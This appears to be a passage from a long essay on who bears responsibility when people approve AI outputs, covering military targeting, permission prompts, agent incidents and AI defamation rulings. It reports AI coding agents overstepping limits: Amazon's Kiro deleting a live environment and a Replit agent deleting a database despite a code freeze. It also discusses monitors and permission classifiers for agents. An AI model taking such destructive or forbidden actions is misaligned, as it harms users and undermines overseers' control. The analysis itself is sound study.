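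"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, with military needs taken into account. A crew under missile attack may have seconds to verify a target, while planners who choose the day a war begins have much longer to verify a building that has stood in the same place for years. An army can't make a proper check infeasible merely by setting a quota that leaves no time for it. If it could, the duty to check would shrink whenever software produced targets faster. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence in Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That is persuasive if the playground was visible on Google Earth for nine years, though a full judgement would require knowing what the planners checked.

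Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the forces and knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes. The prosecutor must also show that the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes, and that they resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

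This doctrine is a poor fit for a mistaken approval because it requires an underlying crime. The Rome Statute's offence of attacking civilian objects requires intent, and an officer who sincerely believed that the school was a naval building did not intend to attack a school. If the officer committed no crime, the commander has none to answer for. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for unlawful attacks on civilians, which could cover someone who knew that the data might be stale and went ahead anyway. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed a war crime through indiscriminate attacks, including the one on Minab. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

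An earlier American case suggests that mistaken attacks usually lead to discipline rather than criminal charges. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none, reasoning that an unintended attack on a hospital was not a war crime.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation if they break the law of war, even if no court could convict any one of them. For military systems, this partly fills the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because the state owes reparation whoever or whatever made the mistake. But a state's responsibility is hard to enforce, since the International Court of Justice can hear a claim against a state only if that state has consented to its jurisdiction.

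### Who sets the pace

The officer who approves targets controls none of the three quantities in the formula. Commanders decide how many targets to strike, how many people review them, and the deadline for review. The supplier influences both how many candidates arrive and how long each check takes. For example, if the screen shows the date of the last image beside each target, the officer can see it at a glance instead of searching for several minutes.

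Responsibility for the pace therefore belongs mainly to the commander who set it, and to any political leaders who demanded it or cut the staff. The United States could have staffed the 250 eight-hour shifts needed for someone to spend two hours on each of the first 1,000 targets. In the commanders' defence, trained analysts are scarce, secrecy limits how many people can take part, and a slower opening might have given Iran time to hit back. Those are good reasons to strike air defences and missile launchers quickly, but weaker reasons to attack every site on a long list on the first day without rechecking the ones with old records.

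An approver is still responsible for dismissing an alert on the screen or certifying a check she knows she didn't make. But if she had no alert and no time to look further, blaming her alone would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

Palantir's UK head says that militaries decide how to use AI targeting tools, MyJoyOnline reports. That is largely right as a response to criticism of the pace, but less convincing as a defence of the product's design, because the supplier knows, or can find out, how its software treats an old record and whether users can override an alert with one click. Amodei's statement points to another problem, which is that a company can't correct its model's part in a mistake if it doesn't know how the customer used the model. The company therefore has reason to settle what it will be allowed to know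 before it signs the contract.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, as a standard that every attack should meet. The Pentagon's policy instead uses the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither standard sets a minimum time for reviewing a target, and much of the debate has been about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A system that only recommends targets can satisfy a rule against such weapons while leaving the approver little to do.

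Critics of fast approval think this is already happening. In the same MyJoyOnline article, Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, says the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time for "meaningful verification of targets". Steven Feldstein, a former US official, made a similar point to O'Connor and added that when software does most of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, a single design flaw can have outsized effects. A faulty rule for old records, for example, affects every old record in the database, not just the one file a tired analyst might misread.

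*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for control, neither of which mentions time. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the people in charge. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for its effects. If the reports about Minab are right, the process failed the tracking condition years before anyone looked at a screen, because the label was not updated when the compound changed. Another hour spent looking at the same label would not have restored control. A commander who knew how many records were out of date could still satisfy the tracing condition, even if the approver did not.

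Software could still improve on unaided targeting. People have made terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Speed can also protect people. Brennan cites an Air Force commander who credits AI with getting intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. Software can also compare every target on a list with recent images and maps of schools, which no small staff could do by hand in a day.

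Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong and a proper check takes half an hour. One reviewer working around the clock can check 48 in a day. If she picks them at random, she will reach about one of the 20. If the software flags the 40 targets with the oldest records, and 15 of the wrong ones are among them, she can check all 40 in 20 hours and catch 15. The average time per target is still 86 seconds. But the benefit disappears if the software flags 400 targets, leaving her under four minutes for each, or if her commander lets her skip the flagged targets.

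Adding another AI model as a checker might not help. Claude Opus 5.5 classified a primary school in Iran as a military target 69–72% of the time in targeting simulations run by the testing company Vals AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The model came out after the February strike, so the result is not evidence of what happened then, but it suggests that a military should test such a checker on known schools before relying on it.

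Critics and defenders disagree mostly about what commanders will do with the time that software saves. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. A commander could use that time to check each target more thoroughly or to attack more targets. Feldstein says that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that many past mistakes came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this process. He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that would prevent such mistakes. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir has since begun to emphasise civilian protection in its sales pitch, but protective features will save few lives if the commander's schedule leaves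 no time to act on their warnings.

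## Approving the steps of an AI agent

Each time a person approves an AI agent's action, the approval changes what the agent can do next, whereas a recruiter who rejects one of ten applicants leaves the other nine on the shortlist. An agent scaffold is software that lets an AI model take a series of actions. It gives the model a task and some tools, such as commands that move files or edit a website. The model proposes an action, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes another action based on that result.

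A person can approve a plan before the work starts or approve single actions through permission prompts. A plan shows how the steps fit together but describes them loosely, and the agent may depart from it when something fails. A permission prompt shows the exact command but little of its context. Either way, the person usually answers yes or no to one proposal, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. That proposal may be the only one the model generated.

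### Five acceptable steps

Suppose the editor asks an agent to let readers see the court documents behind the fraud story. The reporter's private notes on the story name a whistleblower. Over an afternoon the agent proposes dozens of actions, including these five, and the editor approves them all.

| Step | Proposed action | Why it looks acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a folder and copy the court documents into it | They are public records |
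| 2 | Let anyone with the address open the folder | Readers need access |
| 3 | Link to the folder from the article | The editor asked for this |
| 4 | Move the reporter's other files on the story into the folder | It keeps the material together |
| 5 | List the folder on the site's page of source documents | Readers can find it more easily |

Step 4 publishes the whistleblower's name by putting files in a public folder that would otherwise have held only public records. The same step would have been ordinary tidying if the folder were private. The editor approved making the folder public hours earlier, but the prompt for step 4 shows only the files and the destination, not that the destination is public.

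If nobody could have guessed the folder's address, refusing any one of steps 1, 2 and 4 would have prevented the leak, so each of those approvals scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. Steps 3 and 5 each gave readers a route to the folder, so refusing only one of them would not have prevented the leak, and each approval scores 1/2. Although nobody would blame the editor for letting the agent copy some public records, that approval scores as high as the one for moving the notes.

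An editor who checks each step carefully can still miss a problem caused by a combination of steps. Five actions make 10 pairs and thirty make 435. Most pairs don't interact, but the editor has no list of those that do. Reviewing a plan might not have helped either, since "gather the story's documents and publish them" could describe the right result or the wrong one. A warning from the scaffold whenever files were about to move into a public folder could have helped, and the developer and the deployer decide whether the scaffold displays one.

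### What users do with permission prompts

The most detailed public figures on approvals concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they review. At those rates, a user's answer carries on average at most 0.19 bits of information for a permission prompt and 0.96 bits for a plan. By this measure, a decision on a plan reflects about five times as much of the user's own choice as a decision on a permission prompt.

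Most prompts concern routine commands, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

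An automated classifier, which the company calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it let through. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic gains when customers let its agent run for longer. People guarding their own work might do better, but the gap is large enough that the classifier would probably keep some advantage. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The experiment tested single commands that were dangerous in themselves, so it doesn't measure how often people or the classifier would catch a harmful combination of commands. One relevant feature of the classifier is that it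 checks whether the destination is public before allowing an upload of code.

Many users had already stopped answering permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's classifier now approves most of the actions that users used to approve, which shifts much of the causal responsibility for a bad approval to Anthropic. The company still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

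Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users supervising by watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

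That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But a person can't interrupt in time if the damage takes two seconds. In a separate sample of agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. A scaffold could pause for only those actions and have a person review each one carefully. It would miss step 4, though, which looks reversible because a person can move the files back, even though readers would still know a name they had seen.

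### Agents propose and researchers choose

You can't tell from a coding tool's approval data who makes the larger decisions in a project. Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Atria Dawn* while building an AI model of the same name with the help of agents. They collected 769 task records from 56 participants and asked who had proposed each option and who had chosen it.

In 55.4% of decisions about methods and parameters, the AI proposed and a person selected, which was the most common pattern. People made the final choice in 85.5% of all decisions about methods and parameters, whether a person or the AI had proposed the option, and in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope. The AI proposed only 16.9% of the goals.

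These figures come from the participants' own reports, and people may remember having more control than they did. A participant who accepted an agent's first suggestion without thinking could still have recorded it as a human choice. The study also covers only one project, whose staff had an interest in the outcome.

According to the agents' logs, which don't depend on anyone's memory, the median participant in a group of 22 went from 11 agent actions per prompt to 28.5 over four weeks in August and September 2026. Guo and colleagues don't count this as growing autonomy, because people still gave the direction. But they concede that each decision now rests on a longer chain of work than one person can inspect closely. Many of the researchers also turned off permission checks so that long jobs wouldn't stall. According to the paper, the limits of the agents' authority came from convenience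 rather than anyone's deliberate decision.

The participants also said that they could not have done about a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks without AI. They chose the final goal in 95.4% of those tasks. A person can choose a goal without being able to check the work done to reach it, so a high rate of people choosing the goal is weak evidence that they control the result.

### The Kiro outage

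In December 2025 a small outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, led to a public dispute about whether to blame an AI agent or the person using it. The Financial Times first reported the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

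Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one region, and no customer had asked about it. The company told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. It called AI's involvement a coincidence, because the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

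The newspaper's sources said AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions. They also said the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon's leadership had also set a target for 80% of staff to use Kiro every week and was tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

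The two sides also disagree about how many outages there were. The sources described a second one, involving another Amazon coding tool. In a public statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

An outage can result from both user error and AI error. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but that shows only that the permissions made the outage possible. Whether the AI made a difference depends on whether an engineer working without Kiro would have chosen to delete a live system. Neither account establishes whether Kiro displayed the deletion for approval. If an engineer saw the command and accepted it, "user error" is a reasonable description. If the settings let Kiro proceed without approval, the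 error was in the settings, and whoever configured the role is partly responsible.

Amazon built Kiro, deployed it and employed the engineers who used it, so it was developer, deployer and employer. Attributing the mistake to a user shifts attention from the developer and deployer to a member of staff, which is the pattern Elish describes. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is consistent with Amazon's explanation, since a second reviewer can catch human errors too, but it also shows that Amazon, as deployer, could have required peer review before the outage.

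In a later case, a person rather than the software carried out the harmful step. Discussing outages on its retail site, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this a user error, but added that its own systems had let the error spread further than they should have. This account divides responsibility more fairly than the one Amazon gave for Kiro.

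A team that runs Kiro's servers now uses an agent in a more restricted way. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent produced a diagnosis and a recommended action in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call read them and decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, so the team can put controls on the few that change something. The engineer still depends on the agent's selection of evidence, much as an editor depends on a ranker, but makes one consequential decision instead of hundreds of trivial ones.

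### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. He had been building an app with the agent for nine days and had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that when he questioned the agent, it produced a message admitting to unauthorised commands and to "panicking". According to a press account quoted in the University of Alicante blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit recovered the data.

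Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said it should never be possible, according to Fortune (2025). He didn't blame the user. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for undoing changes and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Lemkin has a much better defence than Amazon's engineers, because he had forbidden the action and they had allowed their agent to make changes. But his instruction was only text, and nothing in the software enforced it. A customer can reasonably expect an agent to obey a freeze, but a professional engineer who knows that the agent may ignore one has some duty to lock the database as well.

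### Finding the step that caused the failure

The Replit agent's message about panicking is poor evidence of what went wrong, because the model generated it afterwards, as it does any other text. Investigators need the log of what the agent did. In automated failure attribution, software searches this log for the step that caused the failure and, if several agents worked together, for the agent that took it.

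In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. They defined the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and their best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time.

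Even a perfect score would not fully settle who is responsible, because choosing the earliest such error is a convention. Under that convention, the error in the leak of the reporter's notes would be the decision to make the folder public, not the later decision to move the notes into it. But the editor had a better chance of noticing the danger at the later step, when anyone who looked could see that the folder was public and that the notes were being moved into it.

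*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) trained monitors to recognise a failing run before it ends, using logs from four benchmarks of web browsing, customer service and computer tasks. All the trained monitors identified failing runs substantially better than chance, and better than a language model without special training. One version sorts an agent's behaviour into a few states that a person can read. On the web tasks, going back to the homepage early had a risk score of 0.857, clicking repeatedly without typing scored 0.518, and a task-specific search scored 0.038.

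A monitor like this could help an approver decide which prompts to spend time on. Some of the web monitor's warnings came, on average, a quarter of the way through a run, early enough for an approver to intervene. But predicting a failure is easier than explaining it. Going back to the homepage may be a symptom of an earlier mistake, and a high score doesn't show who made it.

### Responsibility from provenance records

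Hu and colleagues want to use such records to identify the people responsible. They argue that agent systems should keep explicit provenance, a continuous record of how each result was produced. It would include the agent's actions, the tools it used, the limits on its permissions and how components depend on each other. A separate list would match every component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it. The record would also cover what each party knew, or should have known, before the harm.

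The causal contribution of a party p to a harm is

κ(p) = Pr[harm | the run as it happened] − Pr[harm | the run without p's relevant decisions]

Engineers could estimate κ, a party's causal contribution to the harm, by replaying the run with one component changed. The party's responsibility is then proportional to κ if a reasonably informed actor in its position would have foreseen the harm, and zero if not. Because this standard is objective, a company can't escape responsibility by failing to test its product. The parties' shares, plus a remainder for institutions such as regulators and certifiers, must add up to 1.

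Suppose the leak happens in 90% of replays of the editor's afternoon. If the developer's prompts had marked public folders, the rate would have been 30%, so the developer's contribution is 0.6. If the news site had locked its reporters' notes, the rate would have been zero, so the site's contribution is 0.9. If both could have foreseen a leak and no share of responsibility is left for institutions, the developer's share is 40% and the site's is 60%.

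The editor's share depends on what replaces her approvals in the replay. If a reviewer who refuses everything takes her place, the leak never happens, and her contribution is 0.9. If she too could have foreseen the leak, the shares then become 25% for the developer and 37.5% each for the site and the editor. A typical reviewer would have approved the same steps, so under that comparison her contribution and share are both zero. The right comparison cannot be determined from any log, because it depends on what people are entitled to expect of her.

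The formula also leaves open the size of the institutional remainder, because it fixes the ratio between the parties' shares but not how much of the total they should bear together. The proposal further divides responsibility into dimensions such as law, ethics and professional standards, each of which needs a weight. Hu and colleagues accept that the weights are value judgements, and they want each industry to set and record them before deployment so that people can see and contest them.

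The paper's own example shows how much judgement is needed before any weighting. A web agent typed a badly aimed search query. The paper attributes this to a tool's developer, who failed to specify where the agent should search, but the cause could equally have been the language model or a vague request from the user. The paper treats the end user's responsibility as negligible unless she had authorised the action or been warned about the risk. A person who clicks "approve" has authorised the action, so this exception covers the people whose responsibility is hardest to judge.

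Critics may object that this record-keeping is expensive and favours large companies. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than the cost of records does. Their claim that provenance is the only viable basis for assigning responsibility is too strong, since courts regularly assign fault on incomplete evidence. But good records would have shown whether anyone saw the Kiro deletion before it ran, which is the main open question in that case.

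### The software as the deployer's agent

The law could avoid some of this investigation by making deployers liable for whatever their software does. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that AI agents are agents of the person or organisation that deploys them and that the law should treat them as such. A company is bound by contracts that a human agent signs in its name, and it is liable for errors in summaries its human writers produce. If using software removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software.

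One of Schneier's examples is Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said, just as for the rest of its website. The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation rather than agency law, so the case supports Schneier's conclusion but doesn't adopt his reason for it.

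Agency law assumes two legal persons. Under the American Law Institute's standard statement of agency law, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. The agent then owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Software can neither consent nor owe a duty, so the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The court in *Mobley* didn't face this problem because the alleged agent was a company, Workday.

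The lack of a second person also causes practical problems. An employer usually pays for an employee's negligence at work because the employee has committed a legal wrong. Software has no duty of care to breach, so it may commit no wrong for which the deployer could be liable, just as a commander has no crime to answer for if the subordinate committed none. A human agent who exceeds her authority may also have to compensate the principal, but Kiro has no assets from which to pay compensation.

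Authority is also harder to define for an AI agent. A human agent's actual authority depends on what she reasonably understands her principal to want. A scaffold's permissions determine only what it is technically able to do. Lemkin's freeze withdrew the Replit agent's authority to change anything but left its permissions intact. At Amazon, the phrase "broader permissions than expected" implies that the engineer's access exceeded what the company had intended. A court that equated permission with authority would treat both deletions as authorised.

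Apparent authority applies more easily to AI agents, because it depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe from the principal's conduct. A customer who reads a promise on an airline's website has good reason to rely on it, whether a person or a program wrote it. Lemkin was the agent's user rather than an outsider, so the doctrine does not help him.

It is also uncertain who the principal would be. The editor gives the agent its task, the news site sets its permissions, and the developer trains the model and may block actions that the editor and the site both want. Schneier's answer, the deployer, works well when a company offers a chatbot to the public. It is less convincing when a freelance writer runs a commercial agent on a laptop, because the developer has far more control over the agent's behaviour than the writer.

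Treating the software as an instrument avoids most of these puzzles in contract law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets software form contracts for the people who use it even if nobody reviewed the terms. For accidental harm, a claimant would normally have to show that the deployer was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising the tool. A careful deployer might owe nothing for a harm nobody could have predicted, which is the responsibility gap Matthias described.

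Schneier's argument about incentives is a good reason to close that gap, but it doesn't depend on calling the software an agent. A legislature could make deployers pay for harm their systems do in the course of business, even if no one was careless. The news site would then owe the whistleblower compensation, and a court wouldn't have to decide which of the five approvals was the editor's mistake.

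## Publishing or signing a text that an AI wrote

Whoever publishes an accusation can be liable for it, even if the words came from a freelancer, a reader's letter or another newspaper, so someone who sues over a false news story doesn't have to find out who made the mistake. Lawyers take on similar responsibility for the court filings they sign. Releasing a text matters in law because the text usually does its harm once it reaches other people, and because an identifiable person or company could have held it back. An editor who picks one of eight AI-written news briefs therefore can't escape liability merely by showing that she wrote none of it.

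### The false accusation under defamation law

To win a defamation suit, a person generally has to show that the defendant communicated a damaging statement about them to somebody else. In the United States they usually also have to prove that the statement was false and that the defendant was at fault. For a private person, showing carelessness is normally enough. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant published the statement knowing it was false or seriously doubting it was true.

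The brief accused a named person of fraud, and few statements damage a reputation more. It also reached the site's readers, so the dispute would mostly be about fault.

The editor could argue that she believed the brief and that her employer gave her no court records to check it against. That is a good defense if the person accused is a public figure, because American courts don't treat a failure to investigate as actual malice by itself. It is weaker against a private person, since a careful editor doesn't publish an accusation of crime without seeing the evidence for it. Her employer would normally have to pay damages for her carelessness, so the person accused has more reason to sue the news site than to sue her.

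Many American states accept the wire service defence, which protects a newspaper that reprints a news agency's story with no reason to doubt it. The news site might argue that it also relied on a reputable supplier, but a news agency has reporters who checked the story, and the site knows that language models invent facts. The site might also claim the privilege for fair reports of court proceedings, but that privilege protects only accurate summaries, so it wouldn't cover a brief that names the wrong person.

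The developer would reply that it sent the words only to the editor, and that the site chose to publish them. American law also protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provided, but a sentence composed by the developer's own model probably does not qualify. The developer's better argument is that it warned users to check the output. That warning also counts against the editor and the site, because it shows that they had been told to check.

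### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). No editor had picked or approved the claims, which appeared in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results.

In January, searches that combined the name of the publishers' online shop with the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word. The summary described subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never took place, and advised readers on what to do about them. The system had confused the publishers with other companies. One of its sources, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publishers.

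The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, but the court still granted the order. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached, and nothing stopped its algorithms from generating the same claims again. Each breach of the order can cost Google up to €250,000.

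Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law distinguishes between two kinds of responsibility for such a statement. A conventional search engine is an "indirect interferer" and becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, while a "direct interferer" is liable for its own statements. The judges put Google in the second category because its system had summarised and evaluated the results in its own words and under its own headings, and had made a connection that wasn't in any of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms, so the statements counted as Google's. An order of this kind doesn't require fault, so the publishers didn't have to prove that Google had been careless.

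Google argued at the hearing that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker generally remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. They compared the summaries to magazine covers. A publisher can be liable for a claim on the cover even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the cover. Nothing in the summary indicated that it might be unreliable, and the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

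Checking the links might not have helped users much in telling correct answers from invented ones. The Decoder cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi, which found that Google's summaries were right 91% of the time but that the linked sources didn't support 56% of the correct answers.

The judges also worried about leaving the publishers with nobody to sue. The owners of the linked websites had never made the accusation, and Google wanted to be liable only for obvious violations. That situation resembles the responsibility gap Matthias described, and the court closed the gap by treating Google, which offered the system, as the speaker.

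The judgment came in preliminary proceedings, where the publishers only had to make their facts credible. Because these publishers had complained, the judges left open whether a duty to check begins only when someone complains. A company that corrects a summary as soon as it hears of an error might fare better in court than Google did.

Google told The Decoder in June that the Munich ruling was not yet final. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that the company was set to appeal. Germany's highest civil court may take up a related question first, since a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal in another case about AI-generated statements. Vetrugno thinks the German rulings are converging. But the Hamm case is about unfair competition, so its outcome may not settle what people can demand when an AI system damages their reputation.

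Google was both developer and deployer in the Munich case, so the court didn't have to say which role made Google liable. The court's point about control over the algorithms would apply to the developer of the news site's model, while its point about presenting users with a finished answer would apply to the site itself. The site is also in a worse position than Google was in one respect, because its own editor read the accusation and chose to publish it.

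### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

A year earlier, in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in the US state of Georgia had rejected a claim over an equally false statement. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for the company without a trial.

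She gave three independent reasons, quoted at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. He knew ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings, and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters hadn't proved fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and as a public figure he also had to show actual malice. Third, he admitted he had suffered no actual damage, and he couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

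| | Munich | *Walters* |
|---|---|---|
| Who could see the claim | Anyone who made the search | One journalist, who didn't believe it |
| Warning | None in the summary itself | Repeated disclaimers |
| Complaint before the suit | By letter, email and online form | No retraction request |
| What the claimant wanted | An order not to repeat the claim | Money |
| Fault | Not required | Required |

The last two rows explain much of the difference. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent facts. The judge replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. The Munich court was willing to impose something like that liability, but its order only required Google to stop and did not award damages. Under the German approach, Walters might have obtained an order against repetition without proving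 negligence or financial loss. In Georgia, the publishers would have needed evidence of fault, and Google's slow response to their complaints might have provided some.

The courts seem to disagree about how closely people read. According to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide for clients by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Georgia standard allows a reasonable reader "time for reflection". The Munich court had in mind people who read the cover and move on. The Munich court's view better describes someone skimming search results or news briefs, while the Georgia standard suits a journalist researching a story.

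Goldman's blog points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, nobody can win this kind of case. It also notes that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard by which a court would judge its care. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects disclaimers to lose force as people trust AI more. She thinks Walters might have struggled in England too, because a claimant there has to show serious harm to reputation. That is hard when the only reader didn't believe the statement.

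The person accused in the news site's brief would have a much better case than Walters, because the editor believed the accusation and the site's readers saw it without the developer's warnings. The judgment would still help the developer on the question of fault, but it would give the site little help, because the site presented the brief as news.

Walters's lawyer said after the ruling that they were considering their options, according to the ABA Journal. Tedone, writing fourteen months later, mentions no appeal. Other American claimants are suing over statements that are harder to dismiss as harmless. The solar company Wolf River Electric says that false statements by Google cost it $24.7 million in 2024. In January 2026 a federal judge found that Google had waited too long to move that case out of state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

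On 24 July 2026 Google also failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's "sensational" theory of actual malice, in which output from Google's own chatbot allegedly incriminates the company. A court should treat such evidence as cautiously as it would treat the Replit agent's message about panicking. Neither the Wolf River nor the Starbuck ruling decides whether Google is liable.

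### When human review removes the label

European law gives publishers a reason to have a person review AI-generated text before publishing it. Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This rule clearly covers a brief about a fraud investigation.

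The duty to disclose doesn't apply if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The news site would meet the second condition by accepting responsibility for what it publishes, as news organisations normally do. It is less clear whether the site would meet the first, because the act doesn't define review or specify how much checking it requires.

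The European Commission's first draft of a voluntary code on labelling, published in December 2025, mainly asked publishers that rely on the exception to record who held editorial responsibility, what staff and procedures they used for the review, when they approved the text and which version they approved. Such a record would show that someone approved the text, but not whether the editor had compared the accusation with the court file.

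An editor who takes the top-ranked brief without reading it shouldn't qualify to publish it without a label, because readers can do without one only if somebody has considered the text on their behalf. If she reads all eight and picks the best written, the site can fairly argue that she exercised "editorial control", since she decided what would appear and could have rejected everything. I think this could succeed on the wording, although it would let a site drop the label without anyone checking a fact. Checking the names and charges against the court file would count as review on any sensible reading.

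The exception removes only the duty to label the text. A properly reviewed brief can still be false, and the person it accuses can still sue. Relying on the exception may even weaken the site's defence, because the site has to say that it controlled the text and took responsibility for it. It would then struggle to persuade a court that the accusation came from the AI rather than from the site.

### Drafters, signers and supervisors in court

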